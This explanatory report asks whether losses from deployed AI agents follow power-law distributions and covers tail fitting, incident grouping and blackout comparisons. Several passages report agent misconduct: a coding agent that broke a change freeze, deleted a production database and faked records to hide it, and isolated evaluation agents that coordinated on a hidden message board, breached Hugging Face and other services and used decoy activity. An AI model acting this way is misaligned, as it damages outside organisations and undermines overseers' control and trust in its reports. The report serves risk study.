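# Do incidents from widely deployed AI agents follow power-law size distributions?

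## What a power law is and why it matters for AI incidents

Event sizes follow a power law when the chance of an event exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. Earthquakes, solar flares and city populations roughly follow power laws, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* is a standard review of such cases. Electricity blackouts also come close to a power law. Most blackouts are small, and a few account for much of the total damage.

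AI agents are AI systems that plan and act through tools or accounts, with little human supervision of each step. They place orders, move funds and change software. As companies deploy them widely, some will cause harm, and the sizes of those harms may also follow a power law. Nobody appears to have fitted a power law to losses from real AI-agent incidents, so the case for one rests on models and analogy.

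Whether incident sizes follow a power law affects how much we can learn from past incidents. If sizes cluster around a typical value, a few hundred records are enough to estimate the average well, and that average is a fair forecast of future damage. Under a power law with a heavy enough tail, one incident can do more damage than all the others combined. The average of past losses is then a poor predictor of future damage, and years without a disaster are weak evidence that none is coming.

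### Incidents, severity and heavy tails

An incident is an event in which an AI agent's behaviour caused real harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, describes one in which a Replit coding agent, despite orders to freeze all changes, deleted a production database and faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The report also describes a study in which two agents met the same scam, each correctly judged it to be fake, and then agreed with each other without checking. An experiment like that demonstrates a weakness, but it is not an incident.

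The distinction excludes much of the public record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events that came to light between 2022 and 2026. A generative AI system acted as the agent in 336 of these, and only 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. That share reflects which events the registry collected and does not measure how risky deployed agents are.

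An incident's severity, or size, is measured on a stated scale, such as dollars lost, people affected or records exposed. The exceedance curve shows, for every size x, the probability that an incident is larger than x. To draw it from data, an analyst sorts the incidents by size and plots the fraction that were larger than each size.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its exceedance curve, which gives the chance that an incident is larger than a given size, falls more slowly than any exponential. An exponential falls by a fixed factor each time the size grows by a fixed amount, whereas a power law falls by a fixed factor each time the size grows by a fixed multiple. The difference is easy to miss among small incidents. Suppose half of all incidents costing more than $10,000 also cost more than $20,000. If the curve is exponential, the chance halves again with every further $10,000, so the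 chance that one of these incidents costs more than $10 million is one half to the power 999, which is effectively zero. If the curve is a power law, the chance halves each time the cost doubles, so it is about 1 in 1,000 at $10 million.

Many writers use "fat tail" and "long tail" to mean much the same thing. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) contrasts body weight with wealth: no one weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that if two random people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely combination is 2.05 metres each. With heavy-tailed losses, by contrast, one enormous loss is a likelier cause of ruin than many moderate losses added together.

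### The power law and two similar shapes

A power law, or Pareto tail, is a heavy tail with this exceedance curve:

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

Here X is the size of a random incident. The rule holds only above a threshold, x_min, because the smallest events rarely fit it. The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α, which is how researchers often first notice a power law. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, plotted the cost of blackouts at five US electricity distributors this way, and the lines were roughly straight for the costliest events. The currency doesn't affect α, because switching from dollars to euros shifts the line without changing its slope.

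A line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can look much the same over a limited range. One is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the values follows a bell curve. It has a heavy tail, but its mean and variance are always finite and its curve bends steadily downwards. If losses are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, about 1 loss in 8 exceeds ten times the median, 1 in 94 exceeds a hundred times, and 1 in 3,600 exceeds a thousand times. The chance falls by a factor of 12 between the first two thresholds and by a factor of 39 between the last two, whereas under a power law the factors would be equal. That bend is hard to see with only a handful of records beyond a hundred times the median.

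The other is the truncated power law, which holds up to some size and then falls off faster. Real quantities have limits (no blackout can cut off more customers than the grid serves), so some truncation is realistic. Ahmad and Dobson use a version with a hard ceiling, x_max:

P(X > x) = (x^(−α) − x_max^(−α)) / (x_min^(−α) − x_max^(−α))

Telling these shapes apart takes a statistical test, and the usual starting point is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman.

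### What changes as the tail index falls

Small changes in α make enormous differences far out in the tail. These figures follow from the untruncated formula:

| Tail index α | Chance of exceeding 10 × x_min | Chance of exceeding 100 × x_min | Chance of exceeding 1,000 × x_min | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million | 1.7 × x_min | finite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 × x_min | infinite |
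| 0.8 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 250 | infinite | infinite |

Sorting losses into bands, each covering sizes ten times as large as the band below, shows why the mean and variance can be infinite. Losses in each band are ten times larger and 10^α times rarer than those in the band below, so the band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean. At α = 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one below it, and the sum is finite. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and at α = 0.8, each adds about 1.6 times as much as the one below. In both of these cases the sum grows without limit, because there is no highest band. The variance depends on the square of the size, so its factor is 10^(2−α), and it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

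When the tail exponent is above 2, the variance is finite and ordinary statistics work. The average of the recorded losses approaches the true mean at the usual rate, so four times as many records halve the typical error.

When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite. The usual margin of error depends on the variance, so it doesn't apply, and the sample average approaches the true average slowly. At α = 1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many records. Most samples also contain too few of the giant losses, so their average is below the true one. The worst 1% of incidents account for about 22% of all damage at α = 1.5, and for about 66% at α = 1.1.

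When α is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean. The average recorded loss keeps growing as more incidents are recorded. At α = 0.8, ten times as many incidents typically raise it by a factor of about 1.8. A budget for the next thousand losses based on the average of the first hundred would usually be too small.

Real losses are finite, and a ceiling on their size makes the mean finite too, but the mean is still hard to estimate. Ahmad and Dobson capped the cost of an event at that of a month-long total blackout. Even with this cap, at four of the five utilities, estimating the mean cost of a large event would take at least a hundred times as many records as estimating the mean logarithm of the cost to the same accuracy. Each utility had between 271 and 701 large events on record, from 6 to 17 years of data. That is several times the 81 harmful events that Kumar and colleagues found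 for generative agents worldwide.

### Two ways of quoting the exponent

Physics papers often quote the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely sizes near x are, instead of the exponent of the exceedance curve. Differentiating the formula above gives a density proportional to x^(−(α+1)), so α is the density exponent minus 1.

Confusing the density exponent with α can make a finite mean look infinite. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month, which sees claims of around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. The post gives the expected profit in a random month as negative infinity, which is correct if 1.5 is the density exponent, since α is then 0.5. But the post also says the insurer sees about $25 million in claims once every ten years or so, which fits more naturally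 if N^1.5 months is the wait for claims of *at least* N million. In that case α is 1.5. With a minimum of $1 million, claims then average $3 million a month and the insurer expects to lose $500,000 a month, though higher premiums could bring it into expected profit.

### Where the question comes from

Concern about tails reached AI safety largely from the study of complex systems, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that is hard to predict from the parts alone. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning, contains an early statement of this concern. Its example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, creating a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues expected future systems to work in more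 connected settings with more feedback loops, "paving the way to more extreme events", and cited in support a 2003 paper by Michael Mitzenmacher on processes that generate power-law and lognormal distributions.

However, much of the same passage is about a different long tail, the endless variety of unusual situations that a self-driving car must handle, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Rare situations don't necessarily produce heavy-tailed losses. A car that misreads a strange sign may crash, but the crash will probably be about as bad as other crashes.

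In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that AI research lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage long-tail risks. Drawing on hazard analysis, they argued that accidents in complex systems grow out of feedback loops and many contributing factors, so searching for a single root cause misses much of the explanation. They define a tail risk as a low-probability risk with potentially large consequences, a definition that fits lognormal distributions as well as power laws. *Summary of ML Safety Course* specifically gives the power law as its example of distributions in which "black swans", outliers with extreme impact, are more common.

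Others applied the idea to law and governance. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argued that policymakers have a responsibility to consider long-term, society-wide risks from AI as well as present harms, citing COVID-19 as evidence that overlooking catastrophic tail events is harmful. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems, their development and their surroundings as complex systems, prone to rare but substantial cascades. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analysed mathematically when sudden jumps in an AI system go together with heavy-tailed outcomes, and noted that there is little empirical data on AI risk.

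Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the distribution of agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling tail risks, which would make coverage much more expensive. Part of their evidence is that the worst cases are getting worse. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy; by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false claims by its AI search feature, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This is weak evidence for a heavy tail, because a chatbot and a search feature are hardly agents in the strict sense, and the largest loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, whatever the distribution. Trout and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single defect could reach thousands of organisations at once, because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments.

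*Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of a textbook on AI safety, uses this kind of spread to distinguish forest fires from shark attacks. A shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so no attack is vastly worse than the rest. Fire passes from tree to tree, so a single fire can grow far larger than the typical one. An agent that deletes one company's database is more like a shark attack, while a fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on may be more like a forest fire.

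Blackouts are a useful comparison because they too can spread, they happen in an engineered system, and utilities have recorded them for decades. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen counted 646 blackouts in North America between 1984 and 2002 and found that their sizes had a power-law tail with α = 1. Engineers and physicists have also built competing models of why large blackouts happen, so we can ask whether incidents from AI agents have similar causes as well as a similar size distribution.

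## Deciding what counts as one incident and how to measure its size

Before drawing an exceedance curve, an analyst has to decide what counts as one incident. Suppose a model update makes coding agents delete files at 300 companies. The analyst could treat each deletion, each affected company, or the whole episode as one incident. If the same flaw causes another wave of deletions months later, the analyst could also count both waves as one incident. All of these choices are legitimate, but they can produce size distributions with very different tails.

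### How merging and splitting change the tail

In an invented example, a flaw hits at least n organisations with probability n^(−1.5) and costs each of them $10,000. If each flaw counts as one incident, the costs follow a power law with α = 1.5, and 1 incident in 1,000 costs $1 million or more. If each affected organisation counts as a separate incident, every incident costs $10,000, so the distribution has no tail.

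Duplicate reports can also make the tail too heavy. Suppose each affected organisation files a report, and the database lists the cost of the whole episode in every report. An episode that hit 100 organisations then appears 100 times. This multiplies the density at each size by that size, which lowers α by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. The damage is the same, but about 1 record in 9 now shows a cost of $1 million or more, and the mean has become infinite.

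Careful cataloguing prevents this kind of double counting. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidate records for their registry of agent incidents, and they give a campaign one record however many victims it had. A record can also stand for a single event, a vulnerability or a coordinated security advisory. Mixing these units suits a catalogue of how agents fail, but fitting the tail of a size distribution requires the same unit throughout.

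Merging matters less when the individual losses have a power-law tail and each incident contains only a modest number of them. A very large total then nearly always comes from one very large loss, so α stays about the same. The choice of unit matters most when incidents become large by reaching many victims, as they would if thousands of companies relied on one faulty model.

### How grid engineers group outages

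Utilities record outages one at a time, and a single storm can cause hundreds. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) therefore grouped outages into events. An event starts with one outage and includes every later outage that begins before crews have repaired all the earlier ones. One very slow repair could join weeks of unrelated outages into one event, so they capped each outage at three hours when grouping. They measured an event's size in customer minutes lost, using the full durations. They then fitted tails to these sizes and found values of α from 0.71 to 1.44 at five US utilities.

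Grouping outages into events leaves fewer data points. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) combined outages that overlapped in time, which reduced 12,715 outages in one area to 3,706 events, an average of 3.4 outages per event. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) started a new cascade whenever successive outages began more than an hour apart. Its 10,942 transmission line outages became 6,687 cascades, an average of 1.6 outages each. The two studies differed in their networks as well as their grouping rules.

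*Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison by applying different grouping rules to the same Massachusetts records. Across a whole state, some outage is nearly always under way, so a rule based only on time keeps adding unrelated outages to the same event. One such event lasted about 22 days, with few outages at any one moment. Also requiring outages to be within 10 km of each other split a single event of 1,266 outages into 174 events. Tighter limits generally produced more events and made the largest ones smaller. The results became less sensitive to the limits as the limits grew, and one large event examined closely stopped changing once the time limit reached four hours.

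Ahmad and Dobson's way of choosing the limits is worth copying because they did not use the fitted tail, so they could not have adjusted the rule, even unintentionally, to get a particular α. They looked for the largest limits that produced the fewest misshapen events, such as those with several separate peaks, and settled on three hours and 10 km. When they then compared the events with weather records, the ten largest all matched known storms, and three storms that struck within two weeks in March 2018 came out as three events.

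Distance means much less for AI agents. Companies on different continents may be running the same faulty model, while two on the same street may have unrelated incidents on the same day. It is better to group incidents by a shared cause, such as a common flaw or a channel through which agents influence one another. Similarly, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues call an incident a "variant" of a known one if it involves the same system, the same causal factors and similar harm. But finding a shared cause may take an investigation, whereas a utility knows when and where each outage happened.

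### The Hugging Face break-in, counted several ways

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The timeline refers throughout to a single attacker, "the agent", so even the number of agents depends on whose records one uses.

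The best public figure for the cost comes from Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. OpenAI had used 3 million hours of GPU time to investigate, which three infrastructure experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a safe guess. By then OpenAI had found that its agents had breached four other services as well. Dividing the $7 million equally shows how much the counting unit matters:

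| Counting unit | Number of records | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 | $7 million |
| Outside service breached | 5 | $1.4 million |
| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | $10,000 |
| Action recovered by Hugging Face | 17,600 | $400 |

For fitting a tail, one incident is the right count. The standard methods assume that records are independent, but these agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Counting 700 incidents would treat one coordinated attack as 700 separate pieces of evidence about how large incidents get. If an analyst added those 700 to the 81 harmful events that Kumar and colleagues found for generative agents, this one attack would make up nine-tenths of the sample.

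It is less clear where the incident begins and ends. According to the timeline that accompanies OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July while repairing the service that hosted it, and agents had built another by 8 July. The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 9 to 13 July, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The incident lasted four and a half days if we count only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, or nearly ten weeks if we count from the first message to the last break-in. A strict rule about gaps in time might split it in two at the point when OpenAI wiped the board, while a rule based on shared cause would probably keep it whole, since the agents behaved in much the same way before and after.

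The incident's size also depends on what is counted. It was enormous by number of agents and substantial by number of systems, with agents running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI. It was small by amount of customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the evaluation, and some operational records of search queries. The number of actions is a poor guide to harm because some of the activity was a decoy, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

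The money figure is also incomplete because it leaves out Hugging Face's own costs. OpenAI may also have taken the computing time from its existing research budget. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* gives a much larger number, $100 million, but that is how much computing power Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to contribute to cyber defence. Analysts should not record this demand as a loss.

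It is also unclear whether an evaluation belongs in a sample of deployed agents. The agents were working with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Few customers would set up agents this way. But the agents did harm outside companies, and a developer running tens of thousands of agents is using them on a large scale, whatever the purpose.

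A study of widely deployed agents would do better to leave evaluation incidents out of its main sample and analyse them separately. That rule has to cover small incidents as well as large ones. Forlini reported that after the break-in, Anthropic checked its own records and found three unrelated cases of its AI doing the same sort of thing. The tail would look too heavy if the sample included evaluation incidents only when they were widely reported, and too light if it excluded the break-in as an outlier.

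### Dollars, people or records

The same incidents can have a different α on each scale. Suppose the number of records exposed in a breach has a power-law tail with α = 0.8, and a breach that exposes 100 times as many records costs only 10 times as much. When the size threshold rises 100-fold in records, the chance that a breach exceeds it falls by a factor of about 40. The same fall takes only a 10-fold rise in dollars, so α for cost is 1.6. Because α is below 1 for records and above 1 for cost, the mean number of records is infinite but the mean cost is finite. In general, if cost grows as the number of records to the power b, α for cost is α for records divided by b.

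A dollar figure can combine different kinds of damage, such as lost data and interrupted business, but few public reports give one. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few of their records had usable information. People affected and records exposed are easier to count, but neither is much use when an agent makes a bad trade.

It also matters whether size is absolute or relative to the organisation. Ahmad and Dobson divide customer minutes by the number of customers served to compare a utility with 11,612 customers to one with 483,970. Dividing by a constant doesn't change α within one utility, but it can change the tail when an analyst pools data from several utilities. Relative size helps in judging how well an organisation copes, but estimating total damage requires absolute size.

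### Why severity grades cannot show a power law

Grades from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) are quick to assign, but they rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another, so grades alone can't show whether losses follow a power law. Suppose 1 incident in 10 reaches grade 2 or higher, 1 in 100 reaches grade 3 or higher, and so on. These figures fit a power law with α = 1 if each grade starts at ten times the loss of the one below, α = 0.5 if it starts at a hundred times, and α = 3.3 if it starts at double. If each grade instead starts $10,000 above the one below, the same figures fit an exponential distribution.

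Grades defined by dollar ranges are more useful, because an analyst can estimate α over the ranges they cover. But the top grade usually has no upper limit. If grade 5 means anything above $10 million, then losses of $20 million and $20 billion get the same grade, and the analyst can't tell whether the power law continues above $10 million or the tail falls off faster. Earthquake magnitudes differ from these grades because seismologists calculate them from physical measurements, each whole step represents the same ratio, and the scale has no top.

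### Harms with no unit and losses that emerge late

Some harms are hard to measure. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm (not an AI agent) contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Many children went into foster care, and families suffered severe financial burdens. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when the harm started or whether it has ended. Harm from a recommendation system can be even harder to record, because it may be spread over thousands of people and undetectable in any one of them.

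An analyst could assign a dollar value to such harms. Using the same value for every person affected only rescales the sizes, so α stays the same as for the number of people. Choosing a value case by case is riskier, because the tail then partly reflects the analyst's opinion of which cases were worst. It is safer to list these incidents separately and to say that the fitted tail doesn't cover them.

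Even losses with a clear unit can take a long time to add up. When Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, on 16 July, it was still assessing whether customer data was affected and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI reported the breaches of four other services on 28 July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when asked the next day that there could be more, according to Forlini. Lawsuits and lasting harm to people can take years to unfold. If the largest losses are the slowest to emerge, recent incidents will look too small and the estimated tail will be too light. Measuring every incident at the same age, say two years after its discovery, reduces this bias but leaves out the newest incidents.

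### Choosing before looking at the data

An analyst who tries several units and scales and then picks one can get almost any tail. It is better to settle these points first, in writing:

1. **Unit.** To study one company's losses, count by organisation. To study total damage, treat all the harm that traces back to one cause as one incident.
2. **Grouping rule.** Make it specific, for example the same flaw with no more than 30 days between harms. Check it against well-documented incidents, and never against the fitted α.
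3. **Scale.** Use one quantity with a real unit and no top grade. Choose dollars if enough incidents have a reliable figure, and otherwise people or records.
4. **Coverage.** Decide whether evaluations count, and how old an incident must be before its size is settled enough to use.
5. **Sensitivity.** Repeat the fit with a looser and a tighter grouping rule. If α crosses 1, the data cannot settle whether the mean is finite without an assumption about what counts as one incident.

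## Fitting a tail and testing it against other shapes

After defining what counts as one incident and how to measure its size, an analyst has to test whether the largest incidents follow a power law and estimate α. *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, sets out the standard procedure. It replaces the older method of drawing a line through the data and reading α off the slope.

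### Why a straight line is not a test

Clauset and colleagues tried the older method on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with α = 1.5. Lines fitted to histograms on logarithmic axes gave exponents of 0.39 or 0.19, depending on bar width, and the reported errors of 0.05 and 0.02 were far smaller than the actual errors. Lines fitted to the exceedance curve came much closer, at 1.48 and 1.49. Their reported errors were still unreliable, because each point on that curve includes all the larger values, so neighbouring points are not independent. Such graphical fits "can be grossly erroneous", according to *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*.

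A straight line can fit the data well even if they don't follow a power law. When Clauset and colleagues took 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all three plots looked roughly straight. R², the usual measure of how well a line fits, doesn't help much, because it can be high for a lognormal over many orders of magnitude. A clearly curved plot is still evidence against a power law.

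### The procedure step by step

The procedure starts by choosing the threshold, x_min. Setting it too low includes small incidents that don't follow the power law, and setting it too high discards incidents that do. Clauset and colleagues try each recorded size as the threshold. For each one, they fit a power law to the incidents at or above it and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted curve and the data on ordinary axes. They keep the threshold with the smallest distance.

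For any given threshold, they estimate α by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the recorded sizes most probable. For a power law this gives a simple formula, the Hill estimator:

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of incidents at or above the threshold and the x_i are their sizes. The formula works because ln(x / x_min) averages 1/α under a power law. The standard error is about α/√n, so an estimate of 1.2 is two standard errors above 1 when n is about 144.

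Every data set has a best-fitting power law, even if it fits badly, so the next step is to test the fit. The analyst generates thousands of artificial data sets the same size as the real one. Their large incidents come from the fitted power law, and their small ones are random picks from the real incidents below the threshold. The analyst repeats the whole fit on each artificial set, including the search for a threshold, and records the gap. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less, and they recommend about 2,500 artificial sets to get p to within 0.01. A high p-value means only that the test did not rule out a power law.

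Finally, the analyst fits other distributions to the same large incidents and compares likelihoods. A distribution's likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the recorded sizes, and the sign of the logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods shows which distribution fits better. A small difference could be luck, so Clauset and colleagues use a test by the economist Quang Vuong, which compares the total difference with how much the difference varies from one incident to the next. A low p-value here means that one distribution clearly fits better, whereas in the simulation test it means that the power law fits badly.

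The comparison needs care when one shape includes the other as a special case. Clauset and colleagues use a truncated power law that fades out exponentially instead of stopping at a hard ceiling. It approaches a pure power law as the cutoff moves far away, so it can never fit worse. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but Not Power-Law Distributed*, point out that the same is true of the lognormal, because a very wide lognormal almost matches a power law over any range that the data cover. A slightly better fit for the lognormal is therefore no evidence for it. To guard against this in their study of individual amounts of unspent bitcoin, they measured how much better the lognormal fits artificial data drawn from a power law, and they checked which distribution better predicted transactions left out of the fit.

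The rule for choosing the threshold can also discard too much data, which makes the estimate of α less precise. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) tested the rule on artificial data that followed a power law throughout, so the best choice was to keep everything. In about 8% of cases the rule discarded more than half the data. The variance of the estimated α was about 88% larger than necessary, and the usual 95% margin of error missed the true α more than 8% of the time. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviewed more than 40 alternatives and noted that analysts often ignore the uncertainty that the choice of threshold adds. Analysts can include it with a method that Clauset and colleagues describe, which resamples the real incidents at random many times, searches for the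 threshold again each time, and measures how much α varies.

### The verdict on US blackouts

Clauset and colleagues applied their method to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. One was a list of 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. The best threshold was 230,000 customers, which left about 59 blackouts in the tail. Above that threshold, α was 1.3 ± 0.3. The simple formula α/√n gives an uncertainty of only 0.17, so the 0.3 presumably includes the uncertainty about the threshold.

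The power law passed the simulation test easily (p = 0.62). The lognormal fitted very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68). The power law fitted better than an exponential, which has no heavy tail, but not by enough to rule the exponential out (p = 0.23). Clauset and colleagues rated the support for a power law as "moderate", meaning that it fits well but so do other shapes.

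That is weaker than the common claim that blackouts follow a power law. The estimate of α, 1.3 ± 0.3, also leaves open whether the mean is finite. Other data sets were hard to settle too. The power law passed the simulation test for 17 of the 24, but Clauset and colleagues found it truly convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They ruled out the lognormal in only one case.

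### A worked example with ten losses

Suppose an insurer fixes a threshold of $1 million in advance and records ten losses above it. In millions of dollars, they are 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 3.8, 6, 11, 30 and 200. Their natural logarithms add to 16.74, so α is 10/16.74 = 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.19.

With ten losses, the exact 95% range around the estimate of 0.60 runs from 0.29 to 1.02, so it just includes values with a finite mean. Taking two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range from 0.22 to 0.98, which would rule out a finite mean, but the standard error is only an approximation for so small a sample. Both ranges assume that the losses follow a power law.

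Leaving out the largest loss, $200 million, raises the estimate of α by about one standard error, to 0.79, but cuts the average loss by three-quarters, from $26 million to $6.6 million. That is a good reason to work with logarithms when losses vary this much, but not to delete the largest loss, which may be the most informative record the insurer has.

The insurer can also compare the power law with an exponential. The best-fitting power law makes these ten losses about 29,000 times as likely as the best-fitting exponential does, and Vuong's test gives a p-value of about 0.01. Without the $200 million loss, the ratio drops to about 7. Nearly all the evidence for a heavy tail therefore comes from one record, so the insurer should check that record before relying on it.

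The same ten losses barely help distinguish a power law from a lognormal. The best-fitting lognormal makes them only 3% more likely than the power law does, and it fits this well by being so wide, with a median of about one dollar, that it is nearly a power law itself. The simulation test doesn't distinguish the two either. The largest gap between the data and the fitted power law is 0.07, which is smaller than in nearly all artificial samples of ten, so p would be close to 1, but ten losses drawn from a lognormal would usually pass the test too.

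### How a fit goes wrong

The most common problem is having too few large incidents, and a long list of small ones doesn't solve it. In the tests by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to about 100 were typically too small to reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. They suggest at least 50 incidents in the tail for estimating α, and about 1,000 for locating the threshold reliably. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (Rosas-Casals and Solé, 2009) had 576 to 897 usable records for each of three measures of size, but only 57 to 157 above the threshold. The 81 harmful events that Kumar and colleagues found for generative agents would be a small sample even if every one had a dollar figure and exceeded the threshold. It is a sign of too little data if dropping one incident changes α substantially, or if the tests reject none of the alternative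 shapes.

Very large samples have the opposite problem, because the test can detect departures too small to matter. Reporting the size of the departure from the power law alongside the p-value helps. Baquero and Menezes rejected the power law for all eight dates they studied, and the departures were five to forty times as large as those in typical artificial data.

An analyst can also choose a threshold to get the result they want. In the Bitcoin data for June 2025, α was 0.71 for amounts above 0.1 bitcoin, which implies an infinite mean, and 1.16 for amounts above 100 bitcoin, which implies a finite one. The automatic rule doesn't always identify one clear threshold. For December 2017, it found three that fitted almost equally well, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest. A plot of α against the threshold shows how much the choice matters. If α levels off over a wide range of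 thresholds, the choice has little effect, but if α keeps drifting, the tail probably isn't a pure power law. Baquero and Menezes fixed their rules before fitting anything and dated every later change.

An analyst can reasonably override the automatic choice of threshold, provided they say so. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, defined a large event as one with at least 10 outages, although the power law fitted best with a threshold of 16 or 20. The lower threshold gave them 558 large events in six years, enough to compare causes and seasons, but the fit was somewhat worse.

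Missing small incidents don't bias the estimate of α if they all fall below the threshold, but the estimate will be too low if larger incidents above the threshold are more likely to be reported. Suppose the true α is 1.2 and an incident ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the database. The estimated α is then about 0.9, which implies an infinite mean even though the true mean is finite. If reporting is complete above some size, the estimate will rise towards 1.2 as the analyst raises the threshold. The estimate also rises with the threshold when sizes are lognormal, so the analyst needs outside evidence, such as a source with compulsory reporting, to distinguish a lognormal from a power law with incomplete reporting.

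Mixing different kinds of incident can hide a heavy tail or create the appearance of a power law. Ahmad and Dobson found α = 1.3 for all large outage events together. When they split the events by main cause, α was 1.03 for trees, 0.50 for weather and 2.51 for everything else. Weather accounted for only 29 of the 558 events, but if the separate fits hold, it accounts for most events with more than about 700 outages, and the pooled α understates the risk of the largest events. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) fitted outages of up to 24 hours separately from longer ones, because maintenance experts said that major faults need different repairs.

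In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) describe an apparent power law that comes from mixing different users. They studied how far 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile travelled between calls or other phone activity. In samples of equal size, individual users' longest trips failed a power-law test 53% of the time, while trips pooled from many users failed only 17% of the time. With two million trips, the pooled data also failed at nearly every threshold. When they reweighted users from before the COVID-19 lockdown to match the travel ranges of users during it, the exponent α rose from 0.67 to 0.81, although nobody's behaviour had changed. An incident database that combines chatbots giving wrong answers with agents moving money could have the same problem, so an analyst should fit each kind of incident separately where there are enough records.

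A hidden upper limit makes the largest incidents smaller than the power law predicts. In the Bitcoin data, the tail followed a straight line for one or two orders of magnitude and then fell below it. The power law fitted to the June 2025 data implied that about nine of the unspent amounts should each exceed all the bitcoin then in existence. It is easy to check whether a fit to other losses also predicts something impossible. For example, an agent that can spend from only one account cannot lose more than the account's balance plus its credit line. But if the limit is well above the largest incident so far, it will not be visible in the data, and the analyst has to work it out from how the system operates.

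The process can also change partway through the record. A new model, or a decision to let agents make larger payments, may produce incidents of a different typical size, and pooling the two periods then creates a mixture. Splitting the record at the date of the change and fitting each part separately can check for this, but it needs a lot of data. With 50 large incidents in each period, α estimates of 1.3 and 0.9 differ by only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Baquero and Menezes had more data, and found that α above any fixed threshold changed little after 2014, even as the number of unspent amounts kept growing.

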